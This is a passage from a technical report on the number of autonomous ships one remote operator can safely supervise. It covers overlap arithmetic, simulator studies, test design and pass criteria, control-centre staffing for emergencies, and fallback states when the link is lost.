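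Part of that increase comes from having more ships. With the fleet fixed at six ships, two operators supervising three each would have 91 overlaps a year between them, while one operator supervising all six would have 228, about two and a half times as many.

The formula also shows that better automation reduces overlaps more by preventing unnecessary calls than by helping the operator deal with them faster. If each ship called twice a day instead of once, there would be twice as many demands and each would be twice as likely to come while the operator was busy, so overlaps would rise fourfold, to 912. If each demand took twice as long, overlaps would only double. However, software that handles the easy cases leaves the operator with the difficult ones. If the ships called half as often but each demand took twice as long, overlaps would fall by half, but a ship that had to wait would wait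 longer.

How long a ship waits for a busy operator depends on more than the average handling time. If every demand takes exactly 30 minutes, a ship that finds the operator busy waits 15 minutes on average for the current task to end. If nine demands in ten instead take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 210, the average is still 30 minutes and the number of overlaps is still 228. But the long events now take up most of the operator's busy time, so a ship that finds the operator busy has probably called during one of them. Ships that find the operator busy now wait 75 minutes on average. An applicant who reports only the average handling time hides this difference, perhaps unintentionally.

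The calculation also assumes that demands come evenly throughout the day. If the demands from all six ships fell within the same eight hours each day, for instance because they all reach port in the morning, the yearly overlaps would triple to 684. A company should work out the figure for its busiest hours.

### From overlaps to risk

Most overlaps are harmless. A ship that wants approval for a small change of route can usually wait, and a ship that cannot wait should enter a fallback state. The dangerous cases are those in which the waiting ship needs help before the operator is free and its fallback also fails:

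> dangerous cases a year = overlaps a year × share that are urgent × chance that the fallback state fails

Suppose that 5 per cent of overlaps are urgent and the fallback fails once in every 100 attempts. With six ships per operator and 228 overlaps a year, there would be 228 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.114, dangerous cases a year, which is about one every nine years for each seat. With three ships, there would be one every 44 years. A fleet of 90 ships would have 1.7 cases a year with six ships per operator and 0.7 with three. In each case, a ship is in trouble with neither a person nor a working fallback to protect it, though not every case would end in an accident.

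If the operator can drop a routine call to help a ship in danger, only the overlaps in which neither ship can wait are dangerous. If 5 per cent of demands are urgent and they occur independently, both ships need urgent help in 0.25 per cent of overlaps, and the risk falls by a factor of 20. A company can count on this reduction only if the operator learns at once that the second call is more urgent, can leave the first ship safely halfway through a task, and still has time to understand the new situation.

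Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates how many remote supervisors a fleet of self-driving cars would need when the cars meet others merging from a slip road. Merging cars cannot wait in a queue, so the method takes a risk threshold from the user and calculates how many supervisors would keep the risk below it.

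The same reasoning can give a limit on ships per operator. Suppose an authority accepts at most one dangerous case per 100 ship-years, where a ship-year is one ship operating for a year. On the figures above, and without assuming that operators can drop a task, three ships per operator give 0.76 cases and four give 1.14, so the limit is three. If the fallback fails once in 200 attempts, the limit rises to six. If it fails once in 50, the limit drops to two. Because a fourfold difference in this one input moves the limit from two ships to six, an authority should ask for the inputs before it looks at the result.

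The chance of failure also has to be measured in the conditions where urgent calls are likely. A ship may stop and hold its position in 99 of 100 trials in calm, open water, but the urgent calls will tend to come in strong winds, heavy traffic or close to land, where stopping is hardest.

### When ships call together

All these figures, like the fan-out formula, assume that ships call the operator independently of each other, and Cummings and Mitchell describe their vehicles as independent. The assumption is wrong in the most important cases, when shared weather, satellites or software cause several ships to call at once.

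If six ships called independently, each would have about a 1 in 48 chance of calling within any particular half-hour, and all six would call within the same half-hour about once in 116,000 years. But the calls are not independent, because a single storm could cause all six ships to call within the same half-hour.

The yearly total of overlaps doesn't show this. If some shared cause made all six ships call together once a month, five would have to wait each time. That would add 60 overlaps to the 228, an increase of only about a quarter, but at 30 minutes per ship, the last ship would wait two and a half hours. With three ships per operator, the last would wait one hour.

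Storms are the easiest shared cause to plan for because they can be forecast. A company can apply its bad-weather limit before the storm arrives. It can also give each operator ships in different seas so that one storm doesn't affect them all. But the operator then has to keep several sets of conditions in mind, which makes it easier to carry over a wrong assumption from one ship to another.

Interference with satellite navigation is a harder case. Jamming can deprive every ship in an area of its position at once, and false signals can mislead ships without setting off an alarm. Interference may also weaken the fallback, because a ship that has to hold its position needs to know where it is. The share of urgent calls and the chance that the fallback fails would then rise together, so multiplying their everyday values would understate the risk.

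A shared software fault can affect sister ships in different oceans, so spreading them out doesn't help. A calculation that assumes ships need help independently leaves out such faults. Suppose that once in ten years a faulty update makes all six of an operator's ships need urgent help at once and also disables their fallback states. The operator can attend to one, leaving the other five unprotected. That averages 0.5 dangerous cases a year, more than four times the 0.114 from independent overlaps. With three ships per operator, the average would be 0.2.

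A company can lower this risk by updating a few ships at a time, never all of one operator's, and by running the fallback on separate software. It should also examine shared causes separately from the formula. For each cause, it can assume that every affected ship needs help at the same time, list how long each can safely wait, and see which ones the operator would reach too late. If there are any, the company needs fewer ships per operator, a better fallback or more people on call.

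### The argument that too few ships bore the operator

Owners have a serious argument that giving an operator a second or third ship makes the first one safer. With one ship that needs 30 minutes of attention a day, an operator on a 12-hour shift would be busy for 15 minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell note that a bored or complacent operator may take anything from seconds to minutes to recognise a problem.

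Adding ships makes demands overlap much more often but barely relieves the operator's boredom. Going from one ship to six raises the time spent on demands from 15 to 90 minutes per shift, which still leaves ten and a half hours of watching. Overlaps increase from none to 228 a year. Keeping an operator occupied for half of the shift would take 24 ships, and the operator would already be busy when almost half of all demands arrived.

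Routine checks fill some of the remaining time, but glancing at green flags for 36 minutes an hour can be as dull as doing nothing. It may be worse, because the operator counts as busy and has no reason to look more closely.

Giving the operator other work is a better remedy, as long as they can drop it as soon as a ship needs attention. They might review the next day's voyage plans, or replay the previous day's encounters to see how the software handled them. The work should not be too absorbing, since the drone operators who missed vehicles in trouble were busy improving a schedule. Shorter watches would also help.

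Having too little to do is a good reason to redesign an operator's job, and perhaps to add a second ship if the overlap calculation allows it. It doesn't justify assigning more ships than the calculation allows.

### The inputs that still need measuring at sea

The figures of one 30-minute demand per ship per day, 5 per cent urgent overlaps and 1 per cent failed fallbacks are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The robot, drone and missile experiments cannot supply the real values because none of them involved a ship. In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* reported no known published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels robustly, with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

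A usable calculation for a particular service would need at least these measurements:

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| Demand rate | Calls per ship per hour, separately for each phase of the voyage, and in poor as well as good conditions |
| Handling time | Every individual time, including the switch from another ship, with the full number of ships assigned |
| Urgent share | How long each ship could have waited, compared with how long the operator was still busy |
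| Fallback failures | Attempts and failures in the waters and weather where the ship would need it |
| Shared causes | Every occasion on which two or more ships called for the same reason |

Companies that already operate ships from shore could collect the demand rate and handling times from their own logs within months. They should run a simulation on the recorded handling times instead of fitting a convenient formula to them. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* assumes an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common, but describes this as unrealistic because service is rarely instantaneous.

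Fallback failures are much harder to measure because they should be rare. If a ship enters its fallback state 20 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be more than 10 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a company needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, and for 0.5 per cent it needs about 600. In the example above, one operator could supervise three ships at a failure rate of 1 per cent and six at 0.5 per cent.

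## Testing the number with operators in a simulator

The overlap calculation treats an operator as either free or busy. A simulator can show what operators do when they are supervising several ships and one gets into trouble, and it can stage collisions that no company would risk at sea. Few researchers have used simulators to compare different numbers of ships. The best evidence comes from an experiment with small ferries at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and a master's thesis adds weaker evidence about larger ships.

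### One ferry or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels. Each person intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. The researchers varied five factors:

- the participant's background (ship navigator or video gamer)
- the time spent watching before the intervention (5 or 30 minutes)
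- the number of vessels (one or three)
- the time available to prevent the accident (20 or 60 seconds)
- decision support (available or not)

The experiment used a randomised factorial design, in which chance determines the combination of conditions each person gets. Researchers can then estimate the effect of every factor from the same 32 people. But five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations, so the 64 interventions provide only about two per combination. The design is therefore much better at showing the overall effect of having three vessels than at showing whether, say, gamers without decision support cope better with three vessels than navigators do.

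Participants performed worse with three vessels, with 20 seconds, and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Watch length affected boredom but had little effect on performance.

*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that gamers had an advantage under some combinations of conditions. The published abstract does not mention this. Both versions reported that supervising three vessels was harder than supervising one, which is a modest reason to trust that finding more.

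### How much worse they did with three

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) analyses what appears to be the same experiment and describes the task in detail. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a 100-metre canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. Stopping put the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the operator took control and moved the ferry with a joystick.

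The researchers checked whether participants took control before the collision, and how far away the two boats were when they did. They counted a takeover as adequate if each boat was still further away than the combined length of boat and ferry, about 15 metres. They also measured how close the boats came while the participant was steering. In interviews, they asked whether participants had noticed the danger beforehand and had a plan for avoiding it.

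Thirteen interventions ended in a collision, ten before the participant took control and three afterwards. Cheng and colleagues used these data to build a Bayesian network, which links conditions such as the available time to the probability of each error. In the harder condition, with three ferries, it gives a 31 per cent chance of failing to take control in time and a 15 per cent chance of failing once in control.

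If the second figure applies only to people who took control in time, the overall collision rate with three ferries is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.15, or about 41 per cent. If half of the 64 interventions involved three ferries, about 13 of those would have ended in a collision, which is also the total for the whole experiment. People with one ferry therefore seem to have had very few collisions or none. These estimates use rounded figures, so the exact split may differ, but "performance was reduced" evidently means more than slightly slower reactions.

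The result still does not show that three ships are too many. The three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic, with 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten, and the additional boats may have caused some of the extra collisions. The screens also changed the task, because an operator with one ferry could stay in the main view while an operator with three had to keep switching.

The time limits were also extremely short for a cargo ship. At 5 knots, the second boat covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds and 150 metres in 60. Available time had the largest effect on takeovers in Cheng and colleagues' analysis, ahead of traffic and the number of ferries. An operator who takes ten seconds to find the right ferry has used half of a 20-second window, but less than 3% of a six-minute one. The experiment is therefore more relevant to harbour ferries than to ships on an ocean passage.

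In other ways the experiment was too easy. The scenario put only one ferry in danger, so participants never had to choose between two emergencies. The researchers also made sure participants could see and hear the warning when there was one, and required them to keep watching the screens. In a real ROC, operators can miss an alarm or look away. The handover also came before the takeover, so participants had already dealt with one emergency and had reason to expect another.

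### One, three or six larger ships

Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, tested more ships per person but far fewer people. He did the research for this Leiden University master's thesis at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some navigation experience supervised medium-sized ships off the Dutch coast and Barcelona. Four supervised one ship each, four supervised three and five supervised six.

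Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. The first was uneventful, to build trust in the automation. Each of the others contained an incident, such as a rudder failure or a ship that suddenly appeared on the chart. The results do not all point the same way:

| Average result | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Rating of own situational awareness (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
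| Reaction time to incidents | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |
| Closest approach, head-on encounter | 0.50 miles | 0.69 miles | 0.58 miles |
| Closest approach, sudden danger | 0.11 miles | 0.03 miles | 0.02 miles |
| Closest approach, technical failure | 0.29 miles | 0.72 miles | 0.35 miles |

Ratings were best with one ship, though only the differences between one ship and six were statistically significant. People supervising three ships reacted fastest on average and usually kept furthest from other ships, but none of these differences was significant.

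The number of ships may still have made a difference. Reaction times varied so much between people that groups of four could reveal only a very large effect. If people with six ships really do take 15 seconds longer to react than people with one, as the averages suggest, a study with this much variation would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

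The ratings cannot replace measurements of performance. Participants who felt more aware of the situation also believed they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from other ships. An owner's report that operators "felt in control" of six ships is therefore very weak evidence about safety.

Arholm's observations of what went wrong are more useful than the averages. Everyone with more than one ship focused too much on one of them at some point, which led to many groundings and collisions among the unattended ships. Twice, a participant with six ships switched one to manual control to slow it down, turned to the others, and came back to find it aground. Both groundings happened in the session without a planned incident, so they resulted from the operator's own actions.

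Some participants also took control of the wrong ship, which caused at least one grounding. When they selected a ship, the radar and steering data changed to that ship but the control window did not. Arholm called the problem "ship confusion". A better interface could prevent much of it, for example by switching every display with one click. Some participants thought they could handle more ships with an improved system.

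The interface had other faults that affected the results. It had no audible alarms, and participants needed eight clicks to see how close another ship would come. The experiment therefore shows that this interface did not work well for supervising several ships, but it does not rule out that another could. Most participants found the traffic too light, which probably made the task easier than it would be in real operation.

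Arholm asked participants how many ships one operator could safely supervise. Their answers ranged from two to more than ten, and only three people gave the most common answer, four. Those who had supervised six ships generally named a lower number. That is weak evidence against six, but it shows why a company should ask for opinions only after people have tried the job.

### Trials that kept the number fixed

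The MUNIN trials are the best-known test of an operator with six ships, but they cannot show whether six is better or worse than any other number. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes how four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through five scenarios over two days: two engine faults, a ship that broke the collision rules, heavy weather, and a precise manoeuvre before a crew boarded. Participants took turns as operator and captain, and a project member played the supervisor to keep the scenarios on track.

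The participants had about two hours of preparation, half of it instruction and practice on the system. One operator missed an alarm while absorbed in other tasks. Another said of the silent alarms, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Some alarms came so late that participants had little time to react. These are good reasons to change the alarms, but there was no comparison group supervising fewer ships, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from supervising six.

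Newer studies have mostly varied something other than the number of ships. For *Foundation models on the bridge*, five people overrode a real ferry during a sea trial while imagining they were captains responsible for ten. Interviews about this exercise could reveal confusing screens, but the other nine ferries were imaginary and added no work. MARIN had 12 naval professionals operate a simulated frigate with four uncrewed vessels over two days to compare two ways of working with the same fleet. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) is a design study and doesn't test how many ferries one person can supervise.

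Outside shipping, *FleetScape* (2026) varied the size of a drone fleet. Pilots' average workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 across the three fleet sizes, while tests of their awareness of the mission gave mixed results.

The studies with ships compare as follows:

| Study | Participants | Ships per operator | Task | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues, with details from Cheng and colleagues | 16 navigators and 16 gamers | 1 or 3 small ferries | Take control and avoid a collision | 5 or 30 minutes of watching | Clearly worse with three, but traffic was also heavier |
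| Arholm | 13 people with navigation experience | 1, 3 or 6 larger ships | Monitor, and intervene in three incidents | Four 30-minute sessions | Higher workload with six than with one; no clear effect on reaction time or distance |
| Man and colleagues | 4 master mariners and 1 engineer | 6 | Handle five scenarios as a team | Two days | Missed and late alarms; no comparison with fewer ships |

These studies support caution about going from one ship to three, especially where operators have only seconds to act. They do not show that two ships are safe, or that six are unsafe in open water.

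### Half an hour is too short to study boredom

Arholm's thesis offers some support for the idea that operators get bored when they supervise too few ships. Participants with one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls, while the others did not. Four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. But Arholm did not formally measure boredom, and the one-ship group did not react significantly more slowly than the rest.

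Veitch and colleagues varied how long operators watched and found only minor effects on performance. In a separate analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that boredom had no significant effect by itself, but did in combination with the time available to respond. A bored operator may need a few more seconds to react, which matters most when only 20 seconds are available.

Both ship experiments ended watching periods after 30 minutes, so they provide little evidence about how well an operator would supervise either one ship or four in the sixth hour of a night watch. Arholm cites a classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which people watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds and their performance fell sharply after about half an hour.

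Arholm also cites a 12-participant study by Pazouki and colleagues that tested whether people notice when maritime automation fails without an alarm. All but one of those without specific training missed the failure. A test that always sounds an alarm leaves out this kind of error, which may be the one that boredom makes most likely.

### Designing a better test

A company that wants one operator to supervise three ships should start by testing the people who will do the job, after they finish training and on the screens they will use. Students and gamers can help designers find faults in a display, but neither their results nor those of experienced captains with an hour's practice on a new system show what trained operators can do. If the company later changes the screens or the collision-avoidance software, it should repeat at least the parts of the test that the change affects.

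Each operator should face comparable events with one ship and with three, in random order. Testing the same people in both conditions keeps differences in skill between groups from distorting the result, a serious problem with groups of four people aged 21 to 72. It also separates the effect of extra ships from general difficulty, since an operator who fails with three ships might also have failed with one. The traffic around each ship should stay the same in both conditions. The company can then repeat both conditions in heavier traffic to measure the effect of traffic.

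Some sessions should last as long as a real watch, including the night watch if the centre has one. Operators should not know whether or when an incident will happen. In Arholm's experiment, three of the four sessions contained an incident, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble. Some test watches should contain no incidents, and on these the company can count unnecessary interventions and ships that operators forget to take out of manual control.

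The events should overlap, because overlapping demands are the main reason to doubt that one operator can supervise several ships. At a minimum, the test should include these cases:

| Event | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A routine request on ship A, then an urgent alert on ship B | Whether the operator drops the routine task and leaves A in a safe condition |
| Urgent alerts on A and B at the same moment | Whether the operator starts with the ship that has less time |
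| An alert on A while B develops a fault that sets off no alarm | Whether the operator still checks the other ships |
| A false position on all three ships | Whether the operator recognises a shared cause |
| A wrong proposal from the software while another ship is calling | Whether the operator still examines the proposal under pressure |

The test should also vary the interval between the two events. An alert that comes ten seconds after another may be easier to handle than one that comes two minutes later, when the operator is already steering the first ship. If the company plans for a colleague to take over one of the ships, that colleague should take part, so that the test measures the arrangement used in service.

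### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Arholm's results show why a company has to set its pass criterion before the test. Someone in favour of three ships could accurately cite the reaction times, which were fastest in that group, while someone against could just as accurately cite the workload ratings or the collisions and groundings.

Arholm saw the lack of an agreed measure of good performance as the main conceptual problem. He measured performance by the closest approach to another ship and counted a larger distance as safer. This works for a near miss, but it can also give a better score to an operator who takes control too early. In the head-on encounter, all but two participants intervened before the automation acted, although it would have kept a distance of one nautical mile. An operator who intervenes this early with every ship is no longer supervising them and will soon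 run out of time.

A better criterion combines several conditions that all have to hold in every run. For a test in open water with three ships, they might be:

- every ship that needs a turn is on a safe new course before it reaches the action distance
- no command goes to the wrong ship
- the operator rejects any unsafe proposal from the software
- no ship stays in manual control without someone steering it
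- the other ships remain safe throughout the incident

The company should count a run as a failure if any of these conditions is not met, even if no collision follows. It should record unnecessary interventions separately and set a limit on them in advance, because one needless turn is less serious than a command to the wrong ship.

Whoever approves the number should see the criterion before the first run and receive the results of every run. A company that can discard a failure because the operator was "having a bad day" can make almost any number pass. A simulator fault is a fair reason to repeat a run, but someone who does not know the result should decide whether to repeat it.

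Ratings of workload and situational awareness are worth collecting because they help explain the results. They can show, for example, that an operator passed only with extreme effort that nobody could sustain through a full watch. Researchers can also measure awareness more directly by freezing the simulation and asking the operator where each ship is and what it will do next. Arholm avoided this because the questions can make people more attentive. A company could freeze the simulation in some runs and leave those runs out of the pass rate.

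### How many runs are enough

Suppose operators complete 60 runs with three ships and pass every one. As with trials of the fallback state, a perfect record still allows for some failures. If the operators really failed 4.9 per cent of the time, the chance of passing one run would be 0.951, and the chance of passing 60 in a row would be 0.951 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. In general, after a number of runs without any failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is:

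> highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 5 per cent for 60. A single failure raises the limit considerably:

| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Whether 5 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the operator has to prevent harm. In the earlier example, six ships that each call once a day make 2,190 demands a year. If 5 per cent of those are urgent, the operators in that seat face about 110 urgent demands a year. If they fail in 5 per cent of these, only the fallback state protects the ship five or six times a year. With a fallback that fails once in 100 attempts, this adds 0.055 dangerous cases a year to the 0.114 that come from overlaps, an increase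 of about half. So even a perfect score in 60 runs with six ships would not rule out a substantial extra risk.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but they are not if the same few people do all of them. Suppose six operators complete ten runs each. In the extreme case, where each person either always passes or always fails, the 60 runs provide only as much information as six, and the highest plausible failure rate among operators in general is 39 per cent. In practice, that limit is between 5 and 39 per cent, depending on how much operators differ. A small company can avoid part of this problem by testing every operator it employs, and then testing new ones before they take a watch.

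Runs also have to resemble the situation that the company's claim covers. If 60 runs consist of 50 routine requests and ten overlapping emergencies, only ten of them test overlapping emergencies. Even if operators pass all ten, the failure rate in those situations could still be as high as 26 per cent. An approval should therefore state the number of runs for each type of event as well as the total.

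Comparing failure rates for two numbers of ships takes even more runs. A company would need about 435 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5 per cent with one ship to 10 per cent with three. It can learn more from each run by recording how much time was left when the ship became safe. A count of passes treats an operator who had three minutes to spare the same as one who had five seconds. If the spare time shrinks sharply with a third ship, the company has a warning long before it sees enough failures to compare.

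### Fitting rare events into a test of reasonable length

It is hard to run large numbers of tests with realistic watches because serious events are rare. In the sample task table, a serious event on an ocean passage happens once a month per ship. With six ships, that is one every five days, or one in every 15 eight-hour watches. A test at that rate would need 900 watches to produce 60 serious events, and even more to produce overlapping ones.

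The company should run two kinds of session. In short sessions, operators deal with one overlapping event after a few minutes of ordinary supervision, so the company can collect hundreds of runs. In full watches, at most one event occurs, and the company compares the reaction times with those from the short sessions. If operators take a minute longer to notice a problem late in a watch, the company should add that minute to the time budget and rerun the short sessions with a minute less warning.

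One event per watch is a compromise, because events are far rarer in service. Reaction times from full watches are therefore likely to be shorter than in real operation, but they are still much better evidence than times from a 30-minute session in which the operator is waiting for the accident.

### What a simulator cannot show

A simulator suits remote operation better than it suits work on a ship's bridge, because a remote operator already sees the ship only on screens. The test can use the same workstation and alarms as the ROC, but it usually lacks the flaws of real data, such as a dirty camera lens, a radar echo that comes and goes, or a link that slows down without failing. A company can narrow this gap by replaying recordings from its own ships, including recordings with these flaws.

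Months of reliable automation are harder to reproduce. Arholm's participants trusted the system more as the sessions went on, but most still doubted its ability to avoid collisions, so they may have watched it more closely than operators who have seen it work for a year. They also knew that someone was observing them and that no ship could really sink. In service, fear might make an operator act faster or freeze, and a simulator cannot reliably show which.

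The thesis *Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels* found that game design principles helped people immerse themselves in the role of a remote operator, but it cautioned that a focus on games could make a research simulator less accurate. For example, exciting events at regular intervals would remove the long quiet periods that make the real job difficult.

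A simulator also cannot supply the inputs for the overlap calculation, because its designers choose them. The designers can include only the failures they think of, so an operator who passes every run might still face an unforeseen fault on two ships at once at sea.

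## Staffing the centre for emergencies, lost links and fatigue

An operator supervising six ships needs someone to take over the other five if one catches fire, so the safe number of ships per operator depends on who else is on watch. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) describes a centre for four ferries on a short crossing. Two operators each monitor a pair of sister ships. All four ferries berth or depart at the same time, so the centre also needs four senior navigators to steer them and a fifth in reserve. A fleet supervisor, two engineers and a system administrator bring the total to 11 people for four ships.

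The same study sets a minimum of four people for a centre whose ships have no crew: a supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. Only the first two are navigators. If the senior navigator has to steer one ship, the supervisor has to watch all the others, and nobody is left to steer a second ship in trouble. Four people can fill the roles on a quiet day, but a company should not assume they are enough for an emergency.

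### An emergency on one of six ships

Suppose one operator supervises ships A to F in open water, and A loses its steering. The operator can keep A and hand over the other five, or hand A to a colleague and keep the rest. Keeping A leaves it with the person who knows its situation best, but requires five transfers. Handing A over requires only one, but the colleague must learn the situation of the ship where there is the least time to act.

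The MUNIN project chose the first option for a ship that needed precise steering. Jung and colleagues expect a centre to set up an emergency response team with its own control station, so that the emergency does not distract the people watching other ships. A centre could use both plans if the operator acts first and the team joins within minutes.

The first minutes might go as follows if one colleague receives all five ships and each transfer takes two minutes. These times are assumptions, and a company should measure its own.

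| Time after the alert | Ship A | Ships B to F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 min | The operator starts work and calls the supervisor | Continue on their approved plans while the supervisor chooses who receives them |
| 2 to 12 min | An engineer and a senior navigator join the operator | The colleague takes over one ship every two minutes |
| After 12 min | The team continues until A is safe | The colleague supervises all five |

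The last ship waits 12 minutes for its new operator. The supervisor should therefore rank the ships by when each will next need a person. If ship E will need a decision about traffic at minute 8, it has to be first or second in line. If two colleagues take over the ships, the last transfer ends at minute 8. Ships with plenty of sea room can slow down to gain time. Stopping all five would usually be a mistake, because someone would then have to get them under way again.

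The new operator has to know:

- where the ship is, its mode of operation and how well its link is working
- what will next need a person's attention, and when
- any defects or temporary limits
- any unfinished business, such as a voyage plan awaiting approval or a radio call to return
- which fallback state suits the ship's present position

In an ordinary change of watch, the outgoing operator explains all this, but in an emergency that operator is busy with ship A. The screens can supply most of the list, though only the operator may know about unfinished tasks. Operators should therefore write these down as they go, even though this adds to their routine work.

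The UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* says managers should schedule transfers between workstations and prepare their teams for a loss of control during a transfer. Transfers in an emergency can't be scheduled, so companies should also rehearse unplanned transfers, including one in which the receiving workstation fails to gain control.

The team may be busy for much longer than an hour. Jung and colleagues point out that people ashore will struggle to assess structural damage or flooding, and can fight a fire only with the automated systems on board. The colleague who took over five ships, expecting to keep them for a few minutes, may have to supervise them for the rest of the shift, in addition to any they already had.

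### Three ways to divide the ships

The centre can give each operator a fixed group of ships, or it can run a shared pool in which whoever is free takes the next ship that needs help. It can also keep fixed groups and add a specialist with no assigned ships, who takes over any ship in trouble.

To compare them, suppose six people watch 30 ships on ocean passages. As in the sample task table, each ship has one serious event a month (720 hours, for a 30-day month) that takes somebody's full attention for an hour. Nobody may watch more than six ships, transfers are instant and events are independent. The fleet then has 365 serious events a year. When one begins, each of the other 29 ships has a 1 in 720 chance of being in the middle of its own.

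| Arrangement | A ship in trouble finds nobody free | Other ships go unwatched, or someone has more than six |
|---|---|---|
| Six operators with a fixed group of five ships each | 2 times a year | 365 times a year |
| Six operators sharing all 30 ships | Practically never | 15 times a year |
| Five operators with six ships each, and a specialist | Once in 20 years | 15 times a year |

With fixed groups, nobody is free when a second ship in the same group gets into trouble while the operator is handling the first. This happens about twice a year (365 × 4 ÷ 720). The larger problem is that every event leaves the operator's other four ships unwatched. Colleagues could take them and stay within six ships each, but the centre would then be running a pool in emergencies and should train for it.

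In the third arrangement, a ship's own operator steps in if the specialist is busy. Nobody is free only if that operator is already handling an earlier emergency. The pool and the specialist both run into the limit of six ships about 15 times a year (365 × 29 ÷ 720), because they have the same number of people. The number of people a centre needs is:

> people on watch = ships in trouble + (remaining ships ÷ most ships one person may watch, rounded up)

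With one ship in trouble, the centre needs 1 + 5 = 6 people. With two, it needs 2 + 5 = 7. A seventh person would reduce overloads from 15 a year to one every three and a half years. But a storm that put ten ships in trouble at once would require 14 people, so "practically never" in the table applies only when emergencies are independent. For emergencies with a shared cause, the centre needs good fallback states and extra people it can call in before the storm arrives.

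Pooling also makes operators less familiar with each ship. If five people share each seat over the week, 30 operators handle 365 events a year, or about 12 each. In a pool, an operator deals with trouble on any particular ship about once every two and a half years. An operator with a fixed group of five ships deals with trouble on each one two or three times a year. Unfamiliarity with the ship was one reason MUNIN's test of remote manoeuvring failed. Jung and colleagues recommend giving one person sister ships, so that the operator does not have to switch between ships with different equipment.

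A company could instead run two pools of 15 sister ships, but each pool would need four people to cope with one emergency, making eight in total instead of six.

For ships in open water, the specialist is probably the best of the three arrangements. The operators keep the ships they know, and most emergencies require only one transfer. It works less well when the time budget is a few minutes, because the specialist may need most of that time to understand the situation, so the ship's own operator has to act first.

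### When the link fails

Extra staff cannot help a ship if the centre has no way to communicate with it. In Rødseth's outline of the MUNIN modes, people ashore monitor a ship in its "fail to safe" mode, but the entry for communication in that mode is "None". They could follow the ship only indirectly, for example by picking up its identification signal through another network or by asking a passing vessel.

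IMO's *MASS Code* covers fallback states and contingency plans in separate sections, and a company needs both, since one concerns the ship's actions and the other people's. Whether a fallback state is safe depends on where the ship is:

| Fallback state | Narrow channel | Open sea | Heavy weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Likely to ground or block the channel | Usually acceptable with enough sea room | The ship may turn side-on to the waves and roll heavily |
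| Anchor | Possible at low speed, with suitable depth and room to swing | Usually too deep | The anchor may drag |
| Hold position | Possible for a ship with suitable thrusters, if the current is weak | Possible, but uses fuel | Wind and waves may overpower the thrusters |

The cruise ship Viking Sky dropped both anchors in winds of about 50 knots but kept drifting towards land, according to Porathe. An owner who lists "anchor" as the fallback for a coastal route should therefore state the strongest wind in which the anchor will hold, and what the ship will do in stronger winds.

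Holding position normally relies on dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses the thrusters to keep the ship at a set position and heading. It needs power, working thrusters and reliable position data, so a blackout or jammed satellite signals can disable it. For *Autonomous and remotely operated service operation vessels in wind farms*, Degrell (2023) interviewed people who operate such systems, a researcher and developers, and concluded that automation or a remote operator could handle work close to installations only if someone on board was monitoring and able to take control. If an uncrewed ship loses its link while holding position beside a wind turbine, nobody is monitoring it or able to take control.

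If a ship loses only its link in a narrow channel, the safest response may be to keep going. With four miles of channel ahead, it can reach open water in half an hour at 8 knots and stop there. The owner then has to show that the software can navigate the channel alone for that half-hour. If the software cannot, and the ship cannot stop safely in the channel either, the ship should not enter without a crew or an escort tug.

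The choice should therefore be made for each leg in the voyage plan. The UK government expects watchkeepers to consider safe states and "abort points" when they plan a voyage. An abort point is the last place where the ship can turn back or wait, so it is the place to check that the link is working well.

A fallback state also has to last until someone restores the link or reaches the ship. A ship 12 miles from shore that drifts towards it at 2 knots will ground in six hours. If the nearest suitable tug is eight hours away, drifting is not a safe fallback. The UK framework includes the physical recovery of a ship after a lasting loss of control. A company should have the tug's arrival time in writing before the voyage.

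Extra staff are useful again when the link returns. If a satellite outage has stopped 30 ships and each takes five minutes to check and restart, six people need 25 minutes to get them all under way. Ships close to land or traffic should come first.

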